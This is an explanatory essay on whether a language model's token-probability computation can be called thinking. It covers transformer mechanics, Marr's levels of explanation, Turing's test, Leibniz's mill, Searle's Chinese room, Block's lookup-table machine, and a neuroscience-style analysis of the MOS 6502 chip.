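# Can a language model's token-probability computation be called thinking, and why does a full record of its numbers not explain it?

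## The numbers inside a language model and the meanings of "thinking"

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation is all arithmetic, and anyone with a copy of the model can record every number in it. Neuroscientists have no comparable record of the brain, since one data point in a brain scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Yet even someone with the model's full record usually cannot explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

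This raises two questions. The first is what an explanation would contain that the record leaves out. Developers and users often say that these systems "think", so the second is in which sense of the word, if any, the computation does so. The questions are separate, since people thought for thousands of years before anyone knew what neurons were, and an engineer can explain a thermostat completely without finding any thought in it.

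### From a prompt to the next token

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how researchers use the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to test a model's grasp of grammar. The next verb has to agree with the plural "keys", even though the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with an identification number. Common short words are usually single tokens. Longer words are often split, and the pieces may not match the word's meaningful parts. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Suppose the cabinet prompt becomes five tokens, one per word.

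Each identification number selects a token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers whose values the model learned in training. The model then works on five lists side by side, one at each token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and each layer reads these lists and adds to their values. The list at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, likens it to a shared memory. It holds little more than the token's identity at the bottom of the stack, but by the top it holds the information used to score possible next tokens.

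A layer makes its additions in two steps. In the attention step, the model computes weights for each position over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of information from them in those proportions. Attention is the only route by which information moves between positions, so the plural of "keys" can affect the verb only if attention carries it, directly or through positions in between, to "cabinet", where the model scores the next token. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately, multiplying its list by stored numbers, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying again.

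The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The numbers the model computes for a particular input are called activations. One run from the input tokens to the scores is called a forward pass.

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more table of parameters. The result is a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

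pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with invented logits of 3 for "are", 2 for "were" and 0 for "is". The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding ten to all three would change nothing. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

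The program then chooses a token. It can take the most probable one every time, but usually it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026), the most human-like text comes from models that occasionally take a less probable token. To control how often this happens, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "are" in the example rises from 0.71 to 0.88. At the ordinary setting of 1, about one draw in 28 would produce the ungrammatical "is", from the same forward pass that produces "are" in most of the others. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt, and the model runs again on six tokens, then on seven, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end.

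### What the scores measure

Softmax and sampling come last and do very little. Softmax only rescales the logits, and the layers' computations have already favoured "are" over "is" by then. Describing a language model as a device that computes token probabilities is accurate, but it leaves out how the layers determine those probabilities.

The meaning of the probabilities also depends on how the developer trained the model. In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in huge amounts of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty. Pietsch gives cross-entropy loss as the usual penalty. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually in the text. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the text continues with "are" and 3.35 if it continues with "is". After pretraining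 alone, then, 0.71 is roughly an estimate of how often "are" would come next in text like the training text.

Keller and Eisenmann describe three kinds of training that follow pretraining. The developer trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on the judgements of human raters, who label outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developer wants. So-called reasoning models also learn to write out a chain of thought, text that precedes the answer, because this improves their results on logic problems. The softmax formula stays the same, but the optimisation target changes. Tokens now get a high score if they help to build a response of the kind that raters preferred or that solved the problem, whether or not such a response is common on the internet. This is one reason Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude from pretraining that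 a model only predicts tokens.

### The size of a complete record

Call the complete record of every number computed in a run its numerical trace. (A chain of thought is something else: it is text that the model writes, and the trace would contain the numbers behind each word of it.) The dimensions of open models are public, so anyone can work out how big a trace is. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model of the same name, describes a version with about 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which makes 131,072 numbers per token if one reads the stream once after each layer, or 135,168 with the initial embedding. Each layer also runs its attention step 32 times in parallel, in units called heads. For the last token of the cabinet prompt, the main entries come to this:

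| Entry in the trace | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, embedding included | 33 × 4,096 | 135,168 |
| Attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads × 5 positions | 5,120 |
| Inner values of the feed-forward steps | 32 × 21,504 | 688,128 |
| Logits | one per token in the vocabulary | 131,072 |
| Total | | 959,488 |

The table therefore counts nearly a million numbers used in choosing one word, and it leaves out the intermediate results inside the attention step and all the activations at the four earlier positions. Other models of this size are similar. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen3-8B has 36, or 147,456 numbers per token, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 16,384, or about two million. Input length affects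 the total more than these differences between models do. Apertus accepts up to 65,536 tokens at once, and for an input of that length the residual stream alone would contain about 8.9 billion numbers, more than the model has parameters.

A complete trace would also list the token numbers and the random draw made in sampling, and it would begin again for every token of the reply. A computer can easily regenerate the whole trace from the parameters, the input and the random draws. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) remarked in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers can have a complete description of an image-recognition or Go-playing network and still not grasp how its processing works.

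### What an explanation would add

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave an influential account of what is missing in such cases. Marr (1982) starts with the example of gas in a bottle. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure at the level of the whole gas, rather than with one equation for each particle, and then show that this description is consistent with what the particles do.

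Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition mathematically. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. For instance, it might use Arabic numerals and add from the right, carrying as needed. The implementational level concerns the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register without any wires or transistors.

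*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes Marr's scheme as a framework for studying language models, and Keller and Eisenmann use it to locate the gap in our understanding. The hardware is understood, the software specifies the sequence of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective. But nobody can read off the model's procedure, meaning a procedure like carrying digits when adding numbers. The sequence of multiplications is not that procedure, because it is the same for every model with that architecture, whatever the model has learned. Even a model with random parameters, which produces gibberish, performs the same sequence.

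In the cabinet example, several procedures would lead to "are". A model might find the grammatical subject and match its number, match the first noun in the sentence, or have stored that "are" tends to follow "keys to the cabinet". The trace of this one run contains the activations of the procedure the model used, but it doesn't identify which procedure they belong to, and the output fits all three. A different prompt helps distinguish them. In "Near the cabinet the keys", the first noun is singular and the subject is plural, so a model that matches the first noun would continue with "is".

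The second prompt provides information about what happens when things change, and on one prominent view in philosophy, explanations consist of such information. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. It places the outcome among the alternatives and shows how the conditions determine which of them occurs, which is more than showing that people should have expected the outcome. A trace records only what happened in one case.

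Anyone with the model's parameters can answer a what-if question by changing "keys" to "key" in the prompt, running the model again and looking at the new scores. This is a large advantage over the study of brains. But each run answers only one question and adds another million numbers to the record, and the results don't show what to expect on an untried prompt. An explanation such as "it matches the verb to the subject" covers an unlimited range of prompts, and a single prompt can show it to be wrong.

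A claim of this sort can also be right about a model's outputs but wrong about its internal workings. Millière and Buckner, drawing on a theory called causal abstraction, say that part of a network implements an algorithm when its internal states map onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable and changing the matching state have corresponding effects. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, the subject's grammatical number, which is either "singular" or "plural". A researcher who edits the matching activations from plural to singular, without changing the prompt, should see the model switch from "are" to "is". An experiment that changes an activation and observes the effect on the output is called an intervention. Millière and Buckner cite one in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model's verb agreement got worse.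 They also warn that the match between network and algorithm is usually approximate in practice, and that some networks use a collection of rules of thumb that no simple algorithm captures.

### Four senses of "thinking"

Even a perfect explanation of how a model arrives at "are" would not settle whether to call the process thinking because, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, the word has no agreed definition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) similarly argues that discoveries about models' inner workings count against the idea that models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Writers on language models use "thinking" in at least four senses, and evidence that matters for one may be irrelevant to another.

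In the most permissive sense, the behavioural one, a thing thinks if it behaves as a thinker does. The classic source is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define the terms, since relying on common usage would mean settling the question by opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

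Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, which might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection a very strong one, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. On that reading, failing the game proves little. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, so a machine could pass without anyone being able to explain how it did so. Millière and Buckner report that the leading language models now reliably pass short controlled versions of the test. People still dispute whether these models think, which suggests that many of them meant more by the question than whether a machine can pass Turing's test.

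By "thinking", they may have meant passing from one state with content to another, where a state has content if it is about something. Millière and Buckner say philosophers commonly require that the state carry information about the thing in question and that the system use that information to produce its behaviour. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, because a state that cannot misrepresent anything is just an effect of its causes, like a reflex. Philosophers usually account for this possibility by asking what the state's history of selection or learning gave it the function of tracking. Grammatical number is a fairly good candidate for content, because researchers can read it from a model's activations and removing it damages the output. But number is a property of words, and it is more contested whether a model also has states about objects such as keys and cabinets, since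 pretraining rewards it only for getting the next token right. Millière and Mollo have argued that later training can supply the function of tracking such objects, because it selects for factually accurate answers.

In a more demanding, inferential sense, to think is to draw conclusions for reasons. Under the philosopher Paul Boghossian's strict version, the "Taking Condition", a step from premises to conclusion is an inference only if the reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion. This requires a reasoner with beliefs, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists find the condition too intellectual because it would rule out unconscious reasoning in people and all reasoning in animals. They look instead at whether the step depends on its particular content. A model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the"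 has an association tied to those words, whereas the rule that takes one from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" works the same way whatever A and B are about. Millière and Buckner find suggestive evidence that transformers can learn such general procedures, but consider the case for reasoning in Boghossian's sense "somewhat tenuous".

The fourth sense of "thinking" is conscious thought, which involves some experience. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson would not grant that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, taken strictly, this standard would also stop anyone from knowing that other people think. Philosophers today distinguish two kinds of consciousness that Jefferson did not separate. Information is access conscious if it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action.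 Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence of something like access consciousness in language models and takes no position on phenomenal consciousness. According to Millière and Buckner, there is an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Most participants in the debate over language models allow that thinking can be unconscious, and for them that consensus settles only the fourth sense of the word. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not believe that anyone had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

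## Leibniz's mill, Searle's room and the lookup table

Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation and ignoring what goes on inside it. Three well-known thought experiments concern the machine's inner workings. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine. The American philosopher John Searle imagined doing a computer's work by hand, and his compatriot and fellow philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a list. Each concluded that the machine lacked something a thinker has, but the missing thing was different in each case, so a reply that works against one argument may fail against another.

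### The mill

In *Monadology*, an essay begun in 1714, Leibniz imagines a machine built so that it thinks, feels and perceives. If it were enlarged, keeping its proportions, until a person could walk into it as into a mill, the visitor would find parts that push one another but nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must occur in a simple substance, meaning one without parts, and never in a machine.

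The argument doesn't depend on anything special about mills. Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, explains that the picture only helps readers to see what a mechanical explanation has to work with. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The nature of a machine consists entirely in the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts.
2. Sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception.
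3. A thing has no natural properties that its own nature cannot explain.
4. Therefore machines do not perceive.

The passage is about perception, which Leibniz defined as a state that represents a multitude in a single thing. He explicitly distinguished perception from consciousness, though modern readers often take the passage to be about conscious experience. He thought people go on perceiving in a dreamless sleep. They are aware of perceptions when they wake, and he believed a perception can only arise from an earlier one, so they must have had some that they didn't notice. Perception in his sense is therefore closest to thinking as having states with content, but he also required that whatever has the state be one indivisible thing.

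Leibniz claimed that sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception. On one reading, which Lodge attributes to Stewart Duncan, he just relies on readers being unable to see how such an explanation would work. That is weak support, because an explanation may exist even if readers can't imagine it. Leibniz knew this, and wrote in a 1702 reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle that being unable to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible unless one can also show where it conflicts with reason.

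Lodge therefore looks for a conflict with reason and finds two candidates in Leibniz's writings. The first is that a perception unites many things in one, whereas matter can always be divided. The second is that perceiving is an activity, whereas matter, as the mechanical philosophers of the time described it, moves only when something else moves it. Neither is likely to persuade someone who thinks that brains perceive, since a brain has parts and is made of matter.

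Another, more general objection is that the visitor is looking at the wrong level. Someone who walked into an enlarged, mechanical version of Marr's cash register would see toothed wheels turning one another but no addition. The register still adds, and the visitor can find this out by learning which wheel positions stand for which digits. Leibniz answered a different suggestion, that the visitor should look more closely. He told Bayle that even eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would bring us no further. He was right, and more decimal places would likewise not make a language model's numerical trace easier to understand. But his answer doesn't meet the objection about levels, because the visitor to the cash register needs a description that groups the wheel positions into digits.

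This objection shows that failing to see perception in the mill is poor evidence that the mill has none, but it doesn't supply the missing description. Anyone can write that description for addition. For states with content, an investigator can at least check whether a machine's parts meet the conditions philosophers commonly set. For conscious experience, there is no agreed account of what to look for, so the objection is weaker against the modern reading of the mill than against Leibniz's own argument.

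The walk would also suggest that brains don't perceive. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), reports an example from the philosopher William Lycan, who asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's sensory cortex. Surrounded by bouncing molecules, they might find it absurd that these events could make up anyone's experience. Leibniz would have agreed, since he wrote to Queen Sophie Charlotte of Prussia that no traces or motions in the brain would ever reveal the source of perception. But anyone who believes that brains do perceive has to say that the walk is misleading there, and then has little reason to trust it for a machine.

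### The room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle criticized computer programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it.

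To test this claim, Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can't tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. In time the rules get so good, and he gets so good at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When the people outside give him a story and questions in English, he answers equally well, but in that case he understands the story.

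The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning into two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more generally that a program is purely formal, meaning that it rearranges symbols by their shape, while a mind has states with meaning. In his view, no amount of such rearranging produces meaning. The argument is again about thinking in the sense of having content, which philosophers also call intentionality. Thirty years later, Searle stated the conclusion in terms of consciousness too, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the original argument doesn't directly support that. He thought machines could think,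 but not merely by running a program. He held that brains are machines that think because of their particular physical and chemical powers, and he left open whether other materials might have the same powers.

Someone could run a language model in the same way. For each token, the model typically multiplies each parameter by an activation and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, leaving out some smaller steps. A person doing one operation a second, nonstop, would need about 500 years for each token. The five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" would take about 2,500 years. The person would then know which identification number had the highest score, and that number would be the one for "are".

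By that time the person would have worked out nearly every number in the trace by hand and would still have no idea why that number came out highest. Searle used his room to argue about understanding Chinese, but it illustrates the problem of explanation just as well. A person can carry out every step of a procedure without learning what it achieves. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich used this idea in a 1961 story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another, and they learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If the same students divided the work perfectly and each did one operation a second, they would need about 132 days to compute a single token of the 8-billion-parameter model.

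### Whether the whole room understands

The best-known reply, the systems reply, grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but says he is only part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

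The last step doesn't follow. A process inside a person can do something that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland's example is that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. Jekyll might understand it if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

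David Cole supports this by pointing out that Searle's memories and opinions have no influence on the replies. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't state Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so we can't tell from his failure to understand them whether anyone does.

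Searle had two further answers. He said that the only reason to suppose there is a second understander in his head is that the Chinese answers are good, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute. He also complained that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. A stomach has inputs, outputs and processes in between that someone could describe as a program, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. These are fair complaints against anyone who says the room must understand because it answers well, but they don't repair Searle's argument. To refute strong AI, he has to show that running the program creates no understanding anywhere, and his own ignorance of Chinese shows only that it creates none in him. McCarthy's "certain other conditions" could also exclude the stomach, if someone could specify them.

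One proposal is that the symbols need the right connections to the world. In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a camera and limbs, so its symbol for a hamburger has something to do with hamburgers. Searle responded that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man could process them and move the robot's arms without knowing it. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of the mind, objected that this shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, which leaves open whether another kind would work. Searle also said that the robot reply concedes that understanding is more than manipulating symbols, and he seems to be right. Someone who uses the reply to argue that a language model understands has to look beyond the program, to how the model's states came to be connected with things such as hamburgers.

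Asking a language model whether it understands won't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT, when questioned in 2024, explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". It also said that it understood English words, but then said that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text would have included much about hamburgers and probably something about Searle, so we would expect such answers whether or not it understands.

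Other critics propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In reply, Searle replaced the symbols in his room with water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse, and had the man turn the valves as the program directs. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this changes the argument. In the original room, Searle could report from his own case that he didn't understand. Nobody can do that for the pipes, which leaves only Leibniz's intuition that waterworks don't think.

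The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle's view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking just as before, but Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words. Searle could accept this, since the chips might lack the powers that neurons have. But the thought experiment doesn't identify those powers or provide a way to check whether a chip has them.

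### Intuitions about very large and very slow machines

The hand calculation gives some idea of the case Searle asked readers to judge. A room that ran a modern language model would take centuries to produce each word, and a man who had internalised the model would have memorised 8 billion numbers. Nobody has any experience of such a man, and several critics argue that our intuitions about cases like this are worthless.

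The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who tests the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet about in a dark room. The room stays dark, and the person concludes that the theory is false, but a hand moves far too slowly to make visible waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle likewise slowed the computation in his room down until it no longer looked like understanding.

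The critics disagree about whether slowness matters. Daniel Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. On that view, the man in the room could lack intelligence while a fast computer running the same program had it. Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports Maudlin's view in the case of understanding, on the grounds that if we met beings who thought a thousand times faster, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

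Maudlin's position seems better for language models, since the same model produces the same scores on fast or slow hardware. If understanding depended on speed, running a model on an old computer could remove its understanding. But if our intuitions fail at this scale, we lose a reason to think that the room doesn't understand, without gaining a reason to think that it does. Searle's report that he doesn't know Chinese still stands, because it doesn't depend on an intuition about anything large or slow. He relies on such an intuition when he goes from saying that he doesn't understand Chinese to saying that the whole system doesn't.

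### The lookup table

If Searle's argument works, it works against every program, so nothing researchers could discover about the procedure inside a language model would affect it. For Block, the procedure is what matters. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever an interrogator might say, so he described a machine that has this capacity but works in a very stupid way.

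Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour, whatever the interrogator said, but that in his judgement had "the intelligence of a toaster". The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps because they are what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this process for the rest of the hour.

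The argument has the following form:

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly were enough for intelligence, every possible machine with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The lookup machine is possible and has that capacity, but it isn't intelligent.
3. Therefore the capacity isn't enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

By "intelligence" Block meant the possession of thought or reason, so his argument is aimed at the behavioural sense of thinking, not at computers. He expected an intelligent machine, if anyone built one, to have mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, even though people had designed it. He also denied that a thinker has to work as humans do. If Martians behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them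 unintelligent.

Block denies that the lookup machine is intelligent partly because its cleverness belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. But this can't be his only reason, because he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by cosmic accident. His deeper objection is that the machine's processing is too elementary. He admits that he can't say what richer processing would consist of, but argues that he doesn't have to, since one can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

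A visitor walking through Block's machine would learn more than the visitor to Leibniz's mill. They could watch it search the tape for a match to the conversation so far, and that one procedure would explain how it produces every reply. They would then have good reason to stop believing that it thinks. Looking inside a machine can therefore provide evidence about whether it thinks, at least when the procedure is simple enough to recognise.

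### How large a table would have to be

Block replies to the objection that nobody could build such a machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He works out its size himself, starting from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Logical possibility is enough, he says, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just meant responding sensibly, an unintelligent machine that responds sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and it plainly isn't one.

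Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without this kind of exponential explosion. Block answered that this grants his point, since it adds a condition about what happens inside. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber agrees that some such condition is needed, but thinks conversation can show whether a machine meets it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he accepts that a lookup machine is conceivable, but argues that under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, no machine that passes the test can be one. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he also takes into account limits on how fast information can travel. According to his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the laws of physics allow a lookup machine to last no more than a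 few seconds.

Block and Shieber can both be right. Block shows that good conversation doesn't by definition amount to thought, and Shieber shows that an actual machine that converses well for several minutes isn't using a complete table. Shieber's result is more useful for understanding an existing language model, and a simpler calculation is enough to apply it.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is more than 10⁹⁰ prompts per parameter. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, or about 12 billion per parameter. A table of unrelated answers to these would need at least 10²⁰ bits, even if every answer were yes or no. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the model has only 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits.

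The model still computes scores for all of these prompts. It can't store a separate answer for each, so it must use the same parameters for huge numbers of different prompts, including prompts that nobody has ever written. A language model is therefore not simply Block's machine.

A model could still memorise a great deal. It could store the continuations of millions of common phrases and have room left for procedures that handle less familiar ones. Block foresaw a machine that combined the two. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine might do as well as most of them with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a set of tricks.

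The tricks he had in mind came from ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words in order of rank. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks out "father" and asks what else comes to mind when you think of your father. It can respond to an unlimited number of sentences that Weizenbaum never saw, with about two hundred lines of code and no table of conversations. Even a very simple program can therefore handle new input, and the size calculation shows only that a language model can do so too.

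In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), the computer scientist Drew McDermott insists that anyone who appeals to the table must mean an exhaustive one and not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This matters because looking up a stored conversation clearly isn't thinking, but whether using a set of tricks counts as thinking depends on the tricks. They might be as crude as ELIZA's, or they might be general methods for solving problems, which Block would have counted in a machine's favour.

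## A microprocessor recorded in full

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) experimented on a real computer chip, whereas the visitors to Leibniz's mill and Block's lookup machine only look at imaginary machines. They recorded everything that happened in the chip and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the recordings. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right answer. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio using their usual methods.

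The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. A simulator uses this wiring to compute the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Their recordings are the chip's equivalent of a language model's numerical trace.

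The methods should have found the structure that any student of computer architecture learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and starts again. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores of one byte each. The circuit that adds bytes is built from circuits that add single bits, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good explanation would identify these modules, describe what each does with its inputs, and show how the larger ones are built from the smaller.

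### What the methods found

Some neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain. Jonas and Kording had a perfect map of the chip, and they used an algorithm to group the transistors around three registers by how they were connected. One group contained transistors that retain a value, two contained mostly transistors that invert a signal, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups correspond to real differences in the circuit, but the transistors are all of one physical type, and the grouping doesn't show that the chip adds numbers or follows instructions. Yet the map alone is enough for the simulator to reproduce the chip's behaviour exactly.

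Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe some of them as Donkey Kong transistors. A neuroscientist who found a cell whose loss abolished just one behaviour might be tempted to reason the same way and call it the cell for that behaviour.

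Suppose one transistor helps determine whether the chip carries a 1 into the last column of a sum. Forcing it on would make some sums wrong and leave others correct. If only Donkey Kong depends on one of the wrong sums before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails to start, and the researchers list the transistor as mattering to one game. But the transistor helps with carrying in every game. If the researchers had tested a fourth game that depended on the same sum before its first frame, they would have listed the transistor as mattering to two games. The list therefore depends on which games they chose and how far they ran them.

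Forcing a transistor on is an intervention, but it worked badly here because there was no explanation to test. In the cabinet example, the researcher predicts how editing the activations will change the verb. Jonas and Kording made no prediction about what a transistor did, and their test had only two possible results. If the game didn't start, the transistor could have had almost any function.

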